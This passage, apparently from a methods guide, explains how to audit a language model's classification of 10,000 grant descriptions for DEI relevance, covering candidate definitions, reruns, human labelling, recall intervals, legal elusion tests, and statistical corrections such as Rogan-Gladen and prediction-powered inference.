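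If the foundation only wants to know whether the applications have changed, it can label both years' applications with the new model and the new definition, and compare 22% with 25%. It doesn't need the old model for this. The new model may still make different errors on the two sets, so people should check a sample from each year. If the old applications are gone as well as the old model, the foundation should start a new series and mark the break, because no new figure can be validly compared with the old 10%.

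## How to audit a classification sweep

An outsider often sees a sweep only after it has finished, as a list of flags with no definition attached. An auditor can still estimate how many of the labels would be right under each definition that the operator could plausibly have meant, and how many depend on the configuration. The audit has five steps:

1. Secure the records, including the documents that the model didn't flag.
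2. Write down two or three definitions that the operator could have meant.
3. Relabel a sample with repeated runs, paraphrases, different threshold wordings and other models.
4. Have people label flagged and unflagged documents under each definition, without seeing the model's labels.
5. Report the results separately for each definition.

Suppose a foundation had a model label 10,000 grant descriptions as related or unrelated to DEI, and the model flagged 2,000 of them.

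### Records and candidate definitions

The auditor needs all 10,000 descriptions with the model's raw replies, because a list of the 2,000 flagged descriptions can't show which ones the model missed. The number of readable answers should also match the number of descriptions. If there are only 9,850, the program may have counted the other 150 as "No".

Some records may no longer exist, as with the model version in the NEH case, but people can still label the documents, and the auditor can rerun the sample on a current model. The rerun will show whether the labels depend on the configuration, but not what the original model would have answered.

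The candidate definitions should come from the policy that authorised the sweep, the wording of the prompt and the operator's own explanations. For the foundation, they might be:

- **any connection:** the description mentions diversity, equity or inclusion, or a group that DEI programmes usually serve
- **promotion:** the project aims to increase diversity, equity or inclusion
- **programme:** the grant pays for a DEI programme, such as training or targeted recruitment

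Each definition needs a few rules and examples so that two readers can apply it the same way. The auditor should settle the definitions before anyone labels a document, since a hostile auditor could otherwise choose the one that makes the sweep look worst. The operator should also say which definition was intended before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempting to pick the most flattering one.

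### Rerunning a sample

The auditor randomly samples 200 flagged and 400 unflagged descriptions and relabels them, changing one part of the configuration at a time. Five repeats of the original prompt, four paraphrases, two other threshold wordings and three other models make 14 passes, or 8,400 labels, which is less work for a model than the original sweep. The auditor runs the repeats first, as a baseline for the other comparisons.

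The sample contains one in ten of the flagged descriptions but only one in twenty of the others, so the auditor has to weight the results. If a paraphrase changes 30 of the 200 flags and 8 of the 400 non-flags in the sample, it would change about 300 + 160 = 460 labels in the whole collection, or 4.6%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 38 of 600, or 6.3%.

The auditor should report changes caused by paraphrases separately from those caused by a different threshold wording, which may be correct.

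### Labelling by people

Readers get the 600 descriptions in random order, without the model's labels or reasons, because a reader who knows that the model flagged a description may look harder for a connection to DEI. At least two readers should label each description under each definition. Preferably, the same two should not do all three definitions, because answering "Yes" under one may influence their answer under the next. With two readers per definition, that makes 3,600 judgements, or about 60 hours at one minute each.

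Readers should see the same text as the model. If they read the full applications instead, the auditor can't tell whether a disagreement arose because the model misread the description or because the description left something out. Readers can check for omissions separately by comparing a smaller sample of full applications with their descriptions.

### Precision, recall and their intervals

Under the promotion definition, the readers confirm 80 of the 200 flagged descriptions and judge that the model should have flagged 4 of the 400 unflagged ones.

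- Precision is 80 / 200 = 40%, so about 800 of the 2,000 flags are correct.
- The miss rate among unflagged descriptions is 4 / 400 = 1%, so the model missed about 80 of the 8,000.
- Recall is 800 / (800 + 80) = 91%.
- Prevalence is 880 / 10,000 = 8.8%.

Each description found among the non-flags stands for 20 in the collection, so the number of misses is very uncertain. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, compared nine ways to calculate an interval for recall. The method Webber recommends adds half a document to each count, simulates how many documents might belong in the parts nobody read, and calculates recall for each simulation. Applied to the foundation's sweep, it gives roughly these results:

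| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40% | 34% to 47% |
| Correct flags | 800 | 670 to 930 |
| Missed descriptions | 80 | 30 to 190 |
| Recall | 91% | 81% to 97% |
| Prevalence | 8.8% | 7.5% to 10.5% |

The upper limit for misses is about six times the lower one. Reading 1,600 unflagged descriptions instead of 400, and finding the same 1% miss rate, would narrow the range to between about 50 and 120 misses.

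The usual normal approximation is unreliable for such small counts. For one set of published results from a legal search competition, it gave an upper limit of 107% for recall. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, its "95%" intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time.

Small samples of unflagged documents also tend to overstate a sweep's recall. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among 100,000 others, so its recall is 25%. If an auditor samples 100 documents each from the retrieved and unretrieved sets, the average estimate is 31%. About one time in twenty, the unretrieved sample contains no relevant documents, so the estimate is 100%.

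Webber found that drawing about 80% of the sample from the unretrieved documents gave close to the narrowest interval for recall, but made the estimate of precision less exact. The foundation's audit draws two thirds from them, which is a reasonable compromise if wrong flags matter as much as missed ones.

### Results for each definition

The same 600 descriptions might produce these results under the three definitions:

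| Definition | Flags confirmed | Misses found | Precision | Recall | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any connection | 170 of 200 | 40 of 400 | 85% | 68% | 25% |
| Promotion | 80 of 200 | 4 of 400 | 40% | 91% | 8.8% |
| Programme | 24 of 200 | 0 of 400 | 12% | 100% | 2.4% |

About 2,500 descriptions fit the first definition, and the model flagged too few of them, but it flagged far too many under the other two definitions. An average of the three precision figures would not show how precise the model was under any one definition.

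The 100% recall for the programme definition is also misleading. Finding no misses among 400 descriptions is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean 60 missed descriptions. With only an estimated 240 correct flags, recall could be as low as 80%.

### The elusion test in legal document review

In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers can use an elusion test to estimate how many of them a search through hundreds of thousands of emails missed. Reviewers read a random sample, usually 1,000 to 2,400 documents, from the "null set", the documents that the search didn't retrieve or that reviewers rejected.

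Reading only the retrieved documents can't show how many relevant ones the sweep missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, but they had found only 20% of all the relevant documents.

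A low elusion rate can be just as misleading. In a 2023 patent case, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, published by FindLaw, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of 590,706 and found two relevant ones. That elusion rate of 0.08% implies that the searches missed about 490 relevant documents, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,800. The repeated searches being tested had just produced 54 documents. If those were all the relevant documents the searches could find, their recall was about 10%.

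Philip Favro, the court-appointed official in the dispute, questioned the test for a different reason. A further search term had turned up 28 relevant documents, none of which was in the sample. This is weak evidence against the sample, because a sample of one document in 246 would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. Favro also estimated, from a later and larger count of the null set, that about 530 documents had been missed, which was a better reason to keep searching. He ordered Deal Genius to review the documents that a second new search term had found.

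An audit also needs a sample of the flagged documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from an association of legal document specialists, warns that reviewing only the unflagged documents, or null set, can overestimate recall. In the foundation's sweep, someone who assumed all 2,000 flags were correct would calculate recall as 2,000 / 2,080, or 96% instead of 91%.

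### Mistakes by the readers

Webber's intervals assume that the readers make no mistakes, but even a low error rate matters when misses are rare. If readers wrongly accept one in a hundred descriptions that don't belong, they will report about four misses among 400 descriptions even if the model missed nothing. Another reader should therefore check every reported miss before the auditor multiplies the count by 20.

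Readers also overlook documents. Grossman and Cormack cite a study in which human reviewers found an average of 59% of the relevant documents. If the foundation's readers recognise only 70% of the descriptions that belong, whether the model flagged them or not, both the 800 and the 80 will be too low by the same proportion. Estimated recall will still be 91%, but estimated prevalence will be 8.8% when the true figure is 12.6%. Hiding the model's labels from the readers makes it more likely that their error rates are the same for flagged and unflagged descriptions.

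Checking only the descriptions on which two readers disagree would miss the mistakes they share. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose that an expert review most of the disagreements and a random share of the agreements. The auditor sets the probabilities of review in advance, and a statistical correction then uses the expert's decisions to adjust the other human labels. In their simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the other labels carried useful information. For subjective categories, Chew and Williams define the correct label as whatever the chosen review procedure would give, so even a perfect correction depends on that procedure.

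### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Sometimes an operator needs only the share of documents that belong to the category. Flags include correct ones and false alarms, so

p = rπ + f(1 − π)

where p is the flag rate, π is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a formula from epidemiology that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to language models:

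π = (p − f) / (r − f)

The foundation's sweep flagged 1,200 of the 9,120 descriptions that don't belong, so f is 13.2%. The formula gives (0.20 − 0.132) / (0.909 − 0.132) = 8.8%, the same figure the audit had already found. The formula adds nothing when the error rates come from the same audit, and is useful mainly for applying those rates to another collection.

Suppose the model flags 25% of next year's descriptions. With the old error rates, the estimated prevalence is (0.25 − 0.132) / 0.777 = 15.2%. But this assumes that the error rates are the same on the new descriptions. The model would also flag 25% if prevalence stayed at 8.8% and the false-positive rate rose from 13.2% to 18.6%, perhaps because more applicants used the word "inclusive". A flag rate of 10% would give an estimated prevalence of −4%, which is impossible and suggests that the old error rates no longer apply.

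The denominator, r − f, measures how well the model separates documents that belong in the category from those that don't. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimated prevalence by 1.3 points when the denominator is 0.78 and by 5 points when it is 0.2.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the risk of applying error rates measured on one set of answers to another. When Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions, r − f was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

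The whole correction can also depend on a few documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items from different peer reviews were similar. It estimated the false-positive rate from 94 pairs, three of which the model had wrongly matched, and applied that rate to 65,704 pairs. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%. The study's intervals allow for this uncertainty, but they assume that the rate is the same for all pairs.

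### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the model's total directly, without estimating recall or the false-positive rate. People label a random sample of documents that the model has also labelled, and the average difference shows how far the model's flag rate is off:

prevalence = flag rate in the collection − average of (model label − human label) in the sample

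Here a flag counts as 1 and a non-flag as 0. Suppose readers label 600 descriptions drawn at random from the whole collection. The model flagged 120 of them and the readers flagged 53, so the model's rate is too high by 67 / 600, or 11.2 percentage points. The corrected prevalence is 20% − 11.2% = 8.8%.

The method requires that the labelled sample represent the collection, but the model can be as inaccurate as it likes. An inaccurate model only makes the interval wider, and sometimes wider than if the auditor had ignored the model. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, on the model's contribution:

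prevalence = human flag rate in the sample + λ × (model's flag rate in the collection − model's flag rate in the sample)

With λ = 0 the model's labels have no effect, and with λ = 1 the result is the original method. The best value depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. For the foundation it is about 0.39. These are the approximate 95% margins with 600 human labels:

| Method | Margin around 8.8% |
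|---|---|
| Human labels only, random sample | ± 2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ± 2.7 points |
| PPI++, with λ = 0.39 | ± 1.9 points |
| Separate samples of 200 flags and 400 non-flags | ± 1.6 points |

The original method does worst because this model flags far too many descriptions. The simple audit does best because it already uses the model's labels to decide which descriptions people read. An auditor who only wants the prevalence of a yes-or-no label therefore has little need for the newer methods. They are more useful for averages, regressions and comparisons between groups.

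### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often use labels to compare groups, for example to check whether universities receive more DEI grants than museums. Uncorrected label errors can make these comparisons unreliable. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, even though the labels were 90% accurate.

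Their remedy, design-based supervised learning, gives each document a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R / s) × (Y − g)

Here Y is the human label, and g is a second model's prediction of Y from the first model's label and other information about the document. R is 1 if a person labelled the document and 0 otherwise, and s is the probability that the document was sampled for human labelling. The researcher then runs the analysis on the corrected values.

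In the foundation's audit, s is 0.1 for flagged descriptions and 0.05 for the rest. The simplest prediction is 0.4 for a flagged description and 0.01 for an unflagged one, which gives these values:

| Description | Number | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, not read | 1,800 | 0.4 |
| Flagged, confirmed | 80 | 0.4 + 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.4 |
| Flagged, rejected | 120 | 0.4 − 0.4 / 0.1 = −3.6 |
| Unflagged, not read | 7,600 | 0.01 |
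| Unflagged, found to belong | 4 | 0.01 + 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.81 |
| Unflagged, confirmed as not belonging | 396 | 0.01 − 0.01 / 0.05 = −0.19 |

The values add up to 880, the same total as before. They would be right on average even if the predictions were bad, because the second part of the formula cancels the prediction errors. But a value of 6.4 or −3.6 is meaningless for a single grant. Egami and colleagues list individual classification among the tasks their method isn't suited to.

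The method requires the researcher to know every document's chance of entering the human sample, and that chance must be above zero. If people review only the flagged documents, the unflagged ones have no chance of entering the sample, and no correction of this kind can make up for their absence.

Egami and colleagues also estimated how common various labels were, using 100 human labels per task. For misinformation, an older model's labels were 78% accurate, but the uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true share. The corrected intervals contained it 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. For toxicity, where the model was only 57% accurate, adding its labels to the human ones reduced the error by just 0.1 points.

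Regressions need more human labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found that design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning had smaller errors on average, but on one misinformation dataset it did worse than using the expert labels alone. In their test of remedies, Baumann and colleagues found that corrections can also hide real differences.

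### Whether a model may replace the readers

After an audit, the operator may want to use a model for the next sweep instead of paying people. To test whether a model can replace people, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare it with individual people. Measuring the model's accuracy against human labels isn't enough, because people also disagree with each other.

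At least three people label the same 50 to 100 documents. The auditor then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. Suppose Anna is left out and, of 100 documents, the model agrees better with the others on 10, Anna agrees better on 12, and they tie on 78. Counting ties for both, the model does at least as well as Anna on 88% of documents, and Anna does at least as well as the model on 90%.

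The model is allowed to fall slightly short because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model "wins" against a person if a significance test, corrected for the number of people, shows that its shortfall is smaller than the allowance. With a shortfall of 0.02 and an allowance of 0.15, it wins against Anna. It passes the whole test if it wins against at least half of the people, though Calderon and colleagues say high-stakes uses can require more.

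The basic test works poorly for rare categories. Suppose three readers agree on every document and only two of 100 belong to the category. A program that never flags anything does worse than each reader on only those two documents, so it passes even with the smallest allowance. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, and an auditor can also add more flagged documents to the sample.

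*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of three human labels on each document with the model's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if this raises disagreement by no more than 10%, so an alpha of 0.60 among the people could fall to 0.56. The program that never flags anything would fail, because it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5. This version also works when different people labelled different documents, and about 100 documents are often enough.

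Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Using the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination raised this to 47%, though trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. With at least one method, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, while none passed on hate speech with the standard prompt. An operator can't assume that a model that passed on one category will pass on another, or on the same category under a new definition.

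Passing the test means only that the model's labels fit in with those of the people who took part. If they all misread a rule, a model that makes the same mistake will pass more easily. When people barely agree (an alpha below 0.1), even random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Agreement on some reclaimed slurs in Chance and Chang's audit was too low to qualify.

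### Sorting documents by stability

When each label affects someone, totals are not enough. The auditor has to rerun all 10,000 descriptions, because the sample can't show which descriptions outside it have unstable labels. Running three models with three paraphrases of one definition, twice per combination, produces 18 labels per description.

A description that gets a flag in at least 17 of the 18 is a stable flag, and one that gets at most one flag is a stable non-flag. The labels of the rest depend on the configuration. People then read a random sample from each group. These are invented results for the promotion definition:

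| Group | Descriptions | Share that belongs | Number that belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable flags | 600 | 85% | 510 |
| Depends on the configuration | 1,700 | 20% | 340 |
| Stable non-flags | 7,700 | 0.4% | About 30 |

Allowing one differing label is sensible because perfect agreement becomes less likely with every configuration added. If each label has an independent 2% chance of differing from the usual one, only about 70% of descriptions will get the same label in all 18 configurations. The auditor should therefore choose the cutoff in advance and report it with the number of configurations.

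The auditor should sort the descriptions separately for each threshold wording. A description might be consistently flagged under "any connection" and consistently not flagged under "promotion". Mixing the two sets of results would make its label look unstable, although only the choice of definition is unsettled.

If the labels are used only to estimate a total, the auditor can apply one of the statistical corrections to the 1,700 unstable descriptions. But if a flag could make someone lose a grant, a person should decide each of these cases, because the label depends on which model or paraphrase the operator happened to use, which isn't a good reason for an applicant to lose money. A majority vote over the 18 labels doesn't solve this, because the auditor chose the 18 configurations and a different set could reverse a close vote. A person can read the description, apply the written definition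 and give a reason that the applicant can challenge.

Stable flags are not safe to act on automatically either. In the example, 90 of the 600 are wrong, probably because all three models make the same mistake. Reading these 600 as well as the 1,700 would leave about 7,700 descriptions that nobody reads individually, including around 30 misses. That is reasonable if a missed description does little harm.

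### What an audit cannot decide

The foundation's audit can show that its sweep had 85% precision under one definition and 12% under another, but not which definition the foundation should have used. The reader labels can't settle that question, because each reader followed the definition that the auditor supplied. More readers or better models would only make the figures in the table more exact.

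The choice of definition belongs to the foundation, or to whoever has authority over it. An auditor who picks the most natural definition and reports a single error rate makes that choice for them, and the report doesn't show that a choice was made, just as the original prompt didn't.

Some flags are wrong whichever of the three definitions the foundation chooses. Any grant that promotes DEI or pays for a DEI programme also has a connection to DEI, so the 30 sampled flags that failed the broadest definition fail the other two as well. This suggests that about 300 of the 2,000 flags, and probably between 200 and 400, are wrong under all three. The audit has identified only 30 of them, so someone still has to read the other 1,800 flagged descriptions to find the rest.
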